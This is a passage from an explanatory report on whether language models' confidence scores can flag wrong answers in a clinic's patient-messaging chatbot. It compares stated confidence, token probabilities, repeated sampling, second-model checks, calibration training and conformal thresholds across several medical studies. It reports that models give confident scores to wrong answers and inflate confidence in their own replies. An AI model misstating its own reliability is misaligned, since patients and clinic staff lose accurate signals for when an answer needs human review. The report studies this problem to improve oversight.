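| Sider Fusion | 15 of 237 | 10 of 86 | 12% | 36.3% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 237 | 4 of 71 | 6% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
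| DeepSeek V3 | 5 of 237 | 2 of 35 | 6% | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 3 of 237 | 2 of 32 | 6% | 13.5% | 12.8% |

The threshold would have had almost no effect. With GPT-4o, it would have sent five answers to the nurse, and patients would have received 67 wrong ones. A clinic would gain far more by switching from GPT-4o to Gemini than by applying this threshold to either model.

Four of GPT-4o's five low-scoring answers were wrong, compared with 30% of its answers overall, so having a nurse review them would have been worthwhile. But the model rated 232 of its 237 answers at 8 or higher, and those included nearly all of its errors.

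A useful confidence score should differ between right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues tested whether high scores were more common among right answers than among wrong ones, and found a statistically significant difference for every system except DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek's score therefore has the weakest support of the four, although the comparison includes only five low scores, too few to settle much. Xu and colleagues misread the lack of a significant difference as a strength, and suggest that training on Chinese medical text made DeepSeek's confidence more accurate.

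A high confidence score also did not mean that a model would keep its answer. When the researchers told GPT-4o that its answer was incorrect and asked it to try again, it changed 85 of its 237 answers. It had given at least 80 of those 85 a confidence score of 8 or higher.

### Moving the threshold up

*Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* (Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer with its confidence score, so readers can see the drawbacks of requiring a higher score. GPT-5, with extended reasoning switched on, and GPT-4o, in ordinary chat, answered the same 120 questions from a specialist examination and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

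Neither model gave any answer a score below 7. A threshold of 0.7, which vendors of health chatbots often suggest, would therefore have escalated none of the 240 answers. Higher thresholds would have done this:

| Model and rule | Answers escalated | Errors caught | Error rate among answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, send everything | 0 of 120 | 0 of 16 | 13.3% |
| GPT-5, send 9s and 10s | 13 of 120 | 6 of 16 | 9.3% |
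| GPT-5, send only 10s | 57 of 120 | 11 of 16 | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o, send everything | 0 of 120 | 0 of 18 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, send 9s and 10s | 8 of 120 | 3 of 18 | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o, send only 10s | 61 of 120 | 11 of 18 | 11.9% |

GPT-5's confidence scores are more useful than GPT-4o's. Sending 11% of GPT-5's answers to staff catches 38% of its errors, over three times what random selection would catch. This is encouraging, but with only 16 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, which is too uncertain to plan around. Calculated from the full list of scores, the AUROC is about 0.68 for GPT-5 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. Both models' error counts in the study include two questions that the examiners later struck out, but leaving them out changes little.

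The table also shows that the confidence scores are coarse. The clinic can review 13 of GPT-5's answers or 57, but no number in between, because 44 answers share a score of 9. Reviewing those 44 catches five more errors, about one for every nine reviews. Even then, five wrong answers are sent without review because they scored 10 out of 10.

### Why the scores bunch near the top

A model that gets 90% of its answers right should give confidence scores that average 90%, so some clustering at the high end is expected. The clustering becomes a problem when wrong answers get the same high scores as right ones.

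*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports an extreme case from children's wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a score of 90 for 99.4% of the images, and its AUROC was 0.518. This is an older model working with images, but its scores were nearly constant, as in the earlier example, so a threshold would escalate almost everything or almost nothing.

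Training probably explains much of this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare language models to students who guess on a hard exam. They argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and that developers tune their models to do well on those tests. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, so a model scores best by always guessing.

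The incentive changes if wrong answers lose points. When a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only if

p − k × (1 − p) > 0

which gives

p > k/(1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it has a better than even chance of being right; if it loses nine, the chance should be at least 90%. This is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate public rankings, because adding another test for invented statements would leave the incentive to guess in place.

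This argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It doesn't fully explain why the model also states high confidence, since it could guess and then write "25%". The reason may be that ordinary tests ignore the stated confidence, so they don't reward a model for reporting it accurately.

Human feedback may also push a model's stated confidence upwards. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. This training can teach a model to sound sure, including when someone asks how sure it is.

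The model may still have usable information about its own errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If the model has this information but reports it badly, methods that don't rely on its stated confidence might do better.

Changing the prompt doesn't seem to be enough. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several common prompting strategies on small models that answer questions about medical images, and none consistently improved calibration. Asking the model to reason step by step first gave little or no benefit. Top-K prompts, which ask for several candidate answers with a score for each, were the only partial exception.

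Further training looks more promising. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, retrained two small medical image models with a penalty for badly calibrated confidence scores and a second term that kept the scores from collapsing towards the extremes. Calibration error fell by at least 60% and discrimination improved by at least 26%, without a loss of accuracy. The result suggests that bunching comes from how models are trained and can be reduced, but a clinic that rents a large commercial model usually can't retrain it this way.

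### Models tested in 2026

Stated confidence has become better at separating right from wrong answers since GPT-4o, though unevenly. In March and April 2026, Cacioli tested 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a general exam covering subjects from law to physics. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.765. OpenAI's newer commercial model, GPT-5.4, scored only 0.649, lower than two of the company's smaller open models.

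On MMLU, which is not a medical test, Cacioli found that confidence separated right from wrong answers best in a group of professional subjects that includes medicine, law and accounting, with an average AUROC of 0.750. The averages for formal reasoning and natural science were about 0.66. Cacioli hypothesises that professional questions often depend on a fact the model has either learned or not, whereas a calculation can contain an error in a step that looks correct. Cacioli also warns against reading much into any single model's results by subject.

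Griot and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition, or ability to judge their own knowledge, that medical reasoning requires. They built a test called MetaMedQA. According to Nazzal's summary, models could do well on standard medical questions and still fail to recognise when the right answer was missing, when a question was unanswerable, or when they lacked the knowledge to answer.

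*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint published in May, ran two OpenAI models on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions:

| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

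This is a large change, and it weakens any flat claim that language models can't judge their own medical answers.

Escalating the least confident answers would still miss many errors. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal width, escalating the lowest-scoring 15% of gpt-5.5's answers would catch about 48% of its errors. Roughly 107 of its 207 or so errors on the test would reach patients unreviewed. With an AUROC of 0.65, like GPT-5.4's on MMLU, the same policy would catch about 28% of errors, and choosing 15% of answers at random would catch 15%. These figures are rough because real scores bunch together.

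gpt-5.5 is also still overconfident. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 6.3 points, almost exactly its expected calibration error (ECE). Underconfidence at some confidence levels would have made this gap smaller than the ECE, so the model must have been overconfident at practically every level. Its average confidence was high even on the answers it got wrong. It also failed to recognise nearly half of the unanswerable questions, which is worrying in a service where patients leave out information.

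The smaller model, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of 0.582 on MetaMedQA, close to chance, but 0.876 on Nazzal's invented dementia and depression cases. The higher figure is unreliable because it is based on seven errors, five of them in one type of case with conflicting evidence. Still, the two results together show why a clinic can't assume that a model's AUROC on one set of questions will hold for another.

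### Fewer errors or better doubts

A newer model's AUROC can rise for two reasons, only one of which makes the confidence threshold better at catching the remaining errors. Cacioli separated the two by examining questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence.

Claude Opus 4.1 had 80 such errors. Opus 4.5 answered 35% of those questions correctly, and average confidence on the rest fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. That is still well above a 70% threshold, so a clinic would have to raise its threshold to benefit from the drop.

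Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that Gemma 3 27B had confidently got wrong, and its AUROC was 0.771, up from 0.565 for the older model. It also made 32 new errors, with an average confidence of 90.8%. A clinic using the newer model could expect far fewer errors, but could not rely on a confidence threshold to catch those that remain.

Progress in separating right from wrong answers may also have slowed in some model families. Opus 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.798, and the next two versions scored 0.806 and 0.792, though their accuracy kept rising.

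ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used a measure that punishes confident errors directly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.95², or about 0.90, while a wrong answer given with 50% confidence adds 0.25. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says "25%" would score 0.1875.

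One study tested 15 models on 200 private questions, including spatial puzzles, calculations and facts that nobody could look up. None of the questions were medical. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence scores, and its answers were right more often as the scores rose, as a confidence threshold requires.

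Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than random guessing with honestly stated confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, a small model that was also one of Google's newest in the study. Its confidence scores were nearly all around 25% or between 80% and 100%. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. Boie and colleagues found the same pattern for calibration in the GPT-5 family. Small models suit a busy text-message service because they are cheaper and usually faster, but they may lose more in the quality of their confidence scores than in accuracy.

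The software that reads the confidence score can also fail. In the first version of Cacioli's study, the scores from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B appeared to barely separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. But the program had failed to find a score in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. On the 518 usable answers that remained, the AUROC was 0.800. In a clinic, the same default would have sent about two-thirds of the messages to staff for no medical reason, and a default of 100 would have sent those answers straight to patients.

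## Do other signals find errors better than asking the model?

Boie and colleagues caution that a model's stated confidence is not a standardised internal measure, because each model expresses certainty in its own way. A clinic can instead use confidence scores based on the model's internal probabilities, repeated answers to the same question, a second model or the clinic's own documents. Some of these scores catch clearly more errors than stated confidence, at least on exam questions.

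### The probability of the chosen word

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "The correct answer is: C", the token probability is the probability it gave to "C". The model already calculates this number, so using it adds no delay and needs no extra run, but the supplier has to make it available. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their suppliers did not make token probabilities available when it selected its models in May 2024.

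Researchers gave nine models 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams and asked for an answer letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on both scores. For each score, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Applied to 1,000 answers, of which about 110 would be wrong, their rates for GPT-4o work out as follows:

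| Score | Answers escalated | Errors caught | Error rate among answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | about 380 | 81 of 110 (74%) | 4.6% |
| Token probability | about 280 | 96 of 110 (87%) | 2.0% |

With token probability, staff would review about 100 fewer answers and catch about 15 more errors. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, the share of errors caught rose from 28% to 90%, though the share of right answers sent to staff also rose, from 10% to 34%. Both scores probably look a little better here than they would on new questions, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to test it.

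A clinic can't use the same threshold for stated confidence and token probability. GPT-4o's best cut-off was 92% for stated confidence, but for token probability it was high enough to round to 100%. A clinic that switched to token probability and kept the 92% threshold would send patients many answers that the higher cut-off would have held back.

The advantage in calibration was less clear. Token probability had a better Brier score than stated confidence in all nine models, but for GPT-4o the scores were close, at 0.09 and 0.10. Bentegeac and colleagues call this better calibration, although the Brier score also rewards discrimination between right and wrong answers. On a measure of calibration alone, stated confidence did better for some of the larger models.

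The main problem with using token probabilities in a patient chatbot is that its answers are not single letters. A model that is certain a tablet should be taken with food might split its probability between "Take it with food" and "Take it after a meal", so that each wording has a low probability even though the advice is the same. Bentegeac and colleagues also tried a score built from the probabilities of every token in the reply, and it did worse than the probability of the letter alone. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77, even though those replies followed a fixed template and so varied far less than real replies do.

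Bentegeac and colleagues expect confidence to be harder to estimate in models that reason at length before answering, though they tested none. Once such a model has written a page of argument that ends in "so the answer is C", it may assign "C" a probability near 100% even if the argument is weak.

A token probability is also not the probability that a medical statement is true. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before any test.

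### Asking the same question again

A clinic that can't see token probabilities can run the model several times on the same question and check whether the answers agree. This works because models usually generate words with some randomness, so an answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives will tend to change between runs.

Software can compare sampled answers to multiple-choice questions by counting letters, but with ordinary replies it has to identify which ones mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring disagreement between meanings instead of wordings. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the steps. The software samples several answers, uses a language tool to group those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy, a measure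 of how spread out the answers are across the groups.

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new blood-pressure tablet, and the chatbot writes five drafts. Three advise against it in different words, one says it is fine, and one says it is fine for up to three days. The groups contain 60%, 20% and 20% of the drafts. With p as the share in each group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

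which gives 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464, or 1.37 bits. If all five drafts had meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0. If each had said something different, it would be log₂ 5, or 2.32. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score between 0 and 1:

| How the five drafts divide | Share in the largest group | Entropy (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
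| 4 and 1 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 60% | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| All differ | 20% | 2.32 | 0 |

Without the grouping step, the three drafts that advise against ibuprofen would count as three different answers, and the score would be 0.

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* reports an early medical test of agreement between a model's repeated answers. Google's Flan-PaLM answered each exam question 41 times. When the researchers held back the 45% of questions with the least agreement, as a chatbot might do by passing them to staff, accuracy on the rest reached up to 82.5%. More than one in six of those remaining answers were still wrong.

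In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had four newer models answer 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times each, stating their confidence every time. They also devised a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80, or 48. They cite several studies, including one by Savage and colleagues on diagnosis and treatment, as suggesting that agreement between runs can beat stated confidence, but their own results are mixed.

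| Model | AUROC of stated confidence, first run | AUROC of agreement (entropy score) | AUROC of hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.779 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.755 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.671 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.576 | 0.629 |

Agreement did better than the first stated score in only two of the four models, and only Gemini's improvement is clearly larger than chance would produce with 94 cases. The hybrid score did best in three models but did worse than the first stated score in Claude. Han and colleagues designed the hybrid score after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new cases before a clinic relies on it.

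Running a model several times sometimes improves its answers as well as the confidence score. Claude got 46 cases right on its first run and 52 when the researchers took its most common answer across runs. The other three models gained little or nothing.

Running the model repeatedly takes more time and money. One GPT-5 run took 71 seconds on average, ten took about 16 minutes, and 20 took about 29 minutes. The amount of text processed grew in proportion to the number of runs. GPT-4o took 6 seconds for one run and about two minutes for 20. A clinic could shorten the wait by starting all the runs at once, but it would still pay for each of them. Han and colleagues think that about ten runs are enough, which would mean about 20,000 drafts a day for a hospital that receives 2,000 messages a day.

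### Asking a second model

Comparing the answers of two different models needs only one extra run. The chatbot sends the answer if the models agree, and otherwise a person decides. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this on 300 messages patients had posted to an online doctor service. Each model gave each message one of four labels: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care.

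The researchers tested five pairings of small models and found that how reliable their agreement was depended almost entirely on the label they chose. When both models chose self-care, they were right 91% to 98% of the time. When both chose urgent review, they were right only 24% to 27% of the time, and when both chose emergency care, 45% to 56%.

Most of the wrong agreements on urgent review were probably over-escalations. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed on that label for 66 messages and were correct on 17 of them. GPT-4o-mini gave the label to only ten real emergencies in the whole set, so at least 39 of the other 49 messages needed something less urgent. The prompt encouraged this because it included an instruction to choose the higher-risk label when unsure between two. A clinic might accept such mistakes for the sake of caution, but it couldn't use agreement to decide which patients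 a nurse should see first.

Over all labels, disagreement between models was only slightly better than random selection at finding errors. In Zhou and Li's counts for Llama 3.1 8B paired with Qwen3 8B, Llama alone got about 148 of the 300 messages wrong. The two models disagreed on 108 messages (36%), and sending those to staff would have caught about 71 of Llama's errors (48%). Qwen gave the same wrong label on the other 77.

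A clinic could still let the chatbot handle only the messages that both models label as self-care, and send everything else to staff. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama, the chatbot would have handled 47 of the 300 messages and got one wrong. With Llama and Qwen, using a longer prompt, it would have handled 75 and got seven wrong. These results depend on labels that two researchers settled on together, without a clinician, starting from another model's suggestions. They changed 38% of those suggestions, which suggests how debatable the labels are.

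### Errors that repeat

Token probability and agreement detect an error only if the model could easily have answered differently. Suppose a model learned from old web pages that patients should stop a tablet five days before surgery, and the correct period is now two. It may give "five days" a probability near 100% and repeat it in all five drafts, so the entropy is zero and the agreement score is 1. A second model that learned from the same pages will probably agree.

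Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary. They don't claim that it catches errors like the dose rule in the example, which is wrong but not arbitrary because the model has a consistent source for it.

Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, 13% of GPT-4o's wrong answers had a token probability that rounded to 100%. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini's errors were partly systematic, because its runs agreed closely and taking a vote among them didn't help. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* calculated confidence from agreement between repeated answers to difficult clinical problems. Even the best models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident because they often repeated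 the same wrong answer, and smaller models were worse.

Sampling more drafts doesn't reliably expose an error that the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time, five drafts will all give that answer about 90% of the time. With 20 drafts, a clinic is more likely to see one or two exceptions, but the agreement score stays high. To detect the error, the system needs information from outside the model, such as a document, a known right answer or a nurse's judgment.

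### Checkers and documents

A separate checker can read the draft answer and give its own confidence score. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, built one for questions about medical images. Their system first told the model that it would be penalized for a confident wrong answer. It then challenged the model's answer and passed its reply to a second language model, Llama 3 8B, which set a new confidence score.

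The new scores were much better calibrated but barely more useful for routing. Averaged over three sets of questions, the expected calibration error of one medical model, LLaVA-Med, fell from 0.44 to 0.26, but its AUROC rose only from 0.49 to 0.55. The other three models ended with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.59. The checker mostly lowered scores that were too high and did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. This is not surprising, because the checker, Llama 3 8B, processes only text and had no access to the scans the answers were about.

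A checker is more promising when it has something to check against. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends retrieval, in which the software looks up passages in approved documents and the model writes its answer from them. If the software finds no relevant passage, the chatbot can decline to answer. Retrieval could correct the error in the surgery example if the clinic's leaflet gives the new two-day rule.

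Retrieving documents does not ensure that the answer follows them. CataractBot could use only its hospital's knowledge base, yet it invented the reply about test reports. A support test would compare each claim in the draft with the retrieved text and escalate the draft if any claim had no basis there. In the dizziness example, it would check whether the text says that mild dizziness is common in the first days and whether it supports the advice about standing up slowly and about fainting.

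A draft can pass such a test and still be wrong, because the test checks only whether the documents support it. The draft may match a leaflet that is out of date, or match the right leaflet but be wrong for a patient who has mentioned that she is pregnant. A confidence score based on document support would be high in both cases, so a clinic that uses one has to keep its documents current and check that the software retrieves the passage that applies.

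### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers can also train a model to write more accurate confidence scores. This takes work in advance but adds almost nothing to the cost of each message. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, by rewarding it according to both its answer and its stated confidence p:

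reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If the model states a confidence of p and its true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so the model has an incentive to state its true chance, which ordinary exam scoring does not provide. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

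The questions tested general knowledge, not medicine, and came from five collections, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Training raised accuracy only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but it cut the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

In a further test on 500 questions, answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 were right 78% of the time, up from 24% before training, but only 62 answers reached that level. A clinic using 0.7 as its threshold would catch about 96% of errors, but it would send 88% of the questions to staff, including about two-thirds of those the model got right. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would send 51% to staff and catch about 64% of errors. Much of the high escalation rate is due to the model's weakness, since a well-calibrated model that gets most questions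 wrong will usually have low confidence.

Simpler corrections helped less. Guo and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores by a single formula. It halved the calibration error, but 69% of wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. Temperature scaling also can't change the order of the scores, so it can't help a clinic better choose which answers to review. Training the model to copy target confidence scores reduced overconfidence but lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points.

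The researchers also used low confidence to decide when the model should look something up. Across the five collections, the untrained model answered 25.9% of questions exactly right without retrieval and 28.4% when it always retrieved a passage. The trained model reached 41.6% when it retrieved only at low confidence, which happened on about 48% of questions. Always retrieving lowered the untrained model's score on TriviaQA from 54.8% to 43.0%. A health chatbot could likewise search the clinic's documents before sending a doubtful answer to a nurse, so that she has fewer answers to review.

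Medical results suggest that the training may not carry over to questions from other collections. Senoglu and colleagues retrained MedGemma, Google's small medical model, on one collection of image questions. On new questions from the same collection, its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, higher than any figure for token probability in Bentegeac and colleagues' exam test. On two other collections, it was only 0.64 and 0.51. Calibration error on the hardest collection fell from 0.66 to 0.18 because the model had learned to be less confident in general. A clinic that checked only calibration would think the training had worked there, even though the scores ranked right and wrong answers almost at random.

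On the original collection, by contrast, a rival method that combines several prompts had a lower calibration error than the retrained model (0.05 against 0.18), but an AUROC of only 0.69. Senoglu and colleagues attribute such results to scores clustered near the model's average accuracy, which are of little use for routing.

Models can also be trained to recognise when the case itself is uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise uncertain diagnoses in hospital records. Models without this training recognised them at most 6% of the time, compared with 59% to 66% for trained models. A chatbot with this ability could ask a patient for the missing detail, but the result doesn't show that a confidence score would catch the chatbot's wrong answers.

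### Thresholds with a guarantee

A clinic still has to choose a threshold for whatever score it uses. Conformal methods use a sample of past cases to set a threshold that limits how often a certain kind of mistake happens. They work even if the score isn't calibrated, and they don't require assumptions about why the model makes errors.

Suppose staff check drafts until they have found 99 wrong ones, and rank these by confidence score. The clinic sets its threshold at the fifth-highest score and sends only answers that score above it. Now the chatbot makes another error. If this error is the same kind of case as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. To reach the patient, it would have to be in the top five, so the chance is at most 5 in 100. In general, with n past errors and a threshold at the k-th highest score,

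chance that a new error is sent ≤ k ÷ (n + 1)

The clinic can therefore expect to catch at least 95% of errors. If a tenth of drafts are wrong, the clinic would need to check about 1,000 drafts to find 99 errors.

The guarantee requires that the new error be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A change in the patients or their questions can violate this condition. The guarantee is also an average over all errors, so a clinic could catch 99% of wrong answers about appointments and far fewer of those about doses, and still meet its 95% target if most errors concerned appointments. To get a guarantee for dose errors, the clinic would need a separate sample of them.

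The guarantee also does not limit how many answers staff must review. If the score is poor at identifying errors, the only threshold that meets the target may send everything to staff. On the specialist examination described earlier, the highest possible threshold caught only 69% of GPT-5's errors, so a clinic that wanted to catch 95% of them would have to stop the chatbot from answering at all.

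## Does confidence still track error in patients' own messages?

Nearly all the results so far come from exam questions, which normally include every fact needed to answer them. A patient doesn't know which facts matter, so she may leave out the one that changes the answer.

Suppose a mother texts her clinic's chatbot, "My baby has a temperature of 38.3 and isn't feeding as well as usual." The chatbot drafts standard advice for a feverish baby: offer frequent feeds, check her temperature, and call if she gets worse. The mother hasn't mentioned that the baby is three weeks old. At that age a fever can be the first sign of a serious infection, and a doctor should examine the baby straight away.

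If 1,000 parents send exactly this message and 980 of them have babies old enough for the standard advice, a chatbot that gives its draft a confidence score of 98% is perfectly calibrated for the question as typed. The advice is still wrong for 20 babies. No score calculated from the message can identify those 20, because all 1,000 messages are identical. This is true whether the score comes from token probabilities, repeated drafts or a second model.

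A good confidence score should fall when a patient's message leaves out something important, so that the chatbot can ask a question or bring in a nurse. Several experiments have tested whether this happens.

### Removing the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA, the collection that Boie and colleagues used. In one experiment, they added increasingly strong warnings that clinical details might be missing, but confidence barely changed. With the strongest warning, GPT-5's average confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%, and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%.

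The clinical text was the same in every version, so nothing was actually missing, although the researchers treat this result as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Confidence should follow accuracy, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed at about 83%, so its confidence score correctly stayed the same. GPT-4o's score was too high, but it was also too high before the warnings were added.

The second experiment replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every remaining medical option was wrong. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

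| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence of about 80% or more | Share of errors an 80% threshold would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% | under 1% |

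GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell by 12 points when the right answer was removed. GPT-4o would therefore be the better choice for a clinic that relied on the model to decline, but GPT-5 would do much better with an 80% confidence threshold. That threshold would have caught about 80% of GPT-5's errors on the original questions, and it worked almost as well after the right answer was removed. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that confidence is largely insensitive to lost information. The threshold would probably also send many right answers to staff, since GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only just above 80%.

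The experiment also differs from the mother's message because the patient's story was still complete. It is more like a case where a chatbot's documents don't contain the right answer. A model that could produce the right answer, but wasn't given it as an option, might reasonably be less likely to respond that the information was insufficient.

### Failures in one kind of case

Nazzal varied the evidence itself, using invented cases of memory trouble that ranged from strong evidence of Alzheimer-type decline to strong evidence of depression. At each point in that range, the information was clear, conflicting or incomplete. He tested each of the 45 cases with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials.

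The small model tested, gpt-4.1-nano, handled missing information well. Its stated confidence was about five points lower when information was missing, after adjusting for the strength of the evidence and the prompt. The prompt also asked whether more information was needed, and the model correctly said yes in all 45 trials in which something was missing.

Conflicting information had almost no effect on the model's confidence. When a case had moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline along with signs of depression, the model tended to choose depression. It was right in four of nine trials (44%), while its confidence averaged 73%.

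A threshold couldn't have isolated these cases. The nine trials with moderate evidence of depression and something missing had a slightly lower average confidence, 71%, yet the model got all of them right. Any threshold high enough to catch most of the failing group would also have sent most of these nine to staff. The overall AUROC of 0.876 doesn't show this problem. If a daughter writes that her father keeps forgetting appointments and has lost interest in his garden, the clinic needs to know how the score performs on messages like that.

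There were only nine trials, from three cases. Even if the trials had been independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The newer gpt-5.5 made no errors on the cases that had a right answer. The result therefore shows that a good average can hide a subset of cases with poor accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how common such subsets are in current models.

### Whose answer is it?

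When a clinic asks a model to state its confidence in a separate step, the model usually sees its own draft and rates it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether stated confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. They showed models a question and an answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

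On MMLU, six open models gave the same answer a confidence score averaging 18 percentage points higher when it appeared to be their own. The gap was 27 points when they chose from phrases running from "very low" to "very high" instead of giving percentages. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap was 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases. The percentage-scale gap was under two points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 for Qwen3 30B.

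These averages may not match those in a clinic. The models rated all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers presented as their own were wrong, and many were answers they would never have chosen. But the average gap was still about 16 points in a version of MMLU without options, so the effect isn't limited to multiple choice.

The software can fix this without retraining by pasting the draft into the user's side of the conversation before asking for a score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this improved calibration for nearly every model and method. If every score fell by 11 points, their order would stay the same, but there is some sign that the drop was uneven. Some wrong answers scored close to zero when they seemed to come from the user and up to 60% when they seemed to come from the model. The researchers measured calibration rather than AUROC, so the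 gain for routing is unknown. A clinic that adopted this fix would also have to choose its threshold again.

None of the study's questions came from patients or from long conversations. In a real chat, the model's input includes its own earlier replies. If it told the mother on Friday that her baby could wait until Monday, its confidence in that advice might be too high when she writes again on Saturday, but the study didn't test this.

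### Do medical models abstain when they should?

A model that lacks a necessary fact can also decline to answer. MedAbstain, a test by Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, comes closer to the fever message because it does delete clinical details. The researchers took questions from a US medical licensing exam and from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank, and made four versions of each:

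- the original question
- the original with an added option to abstain
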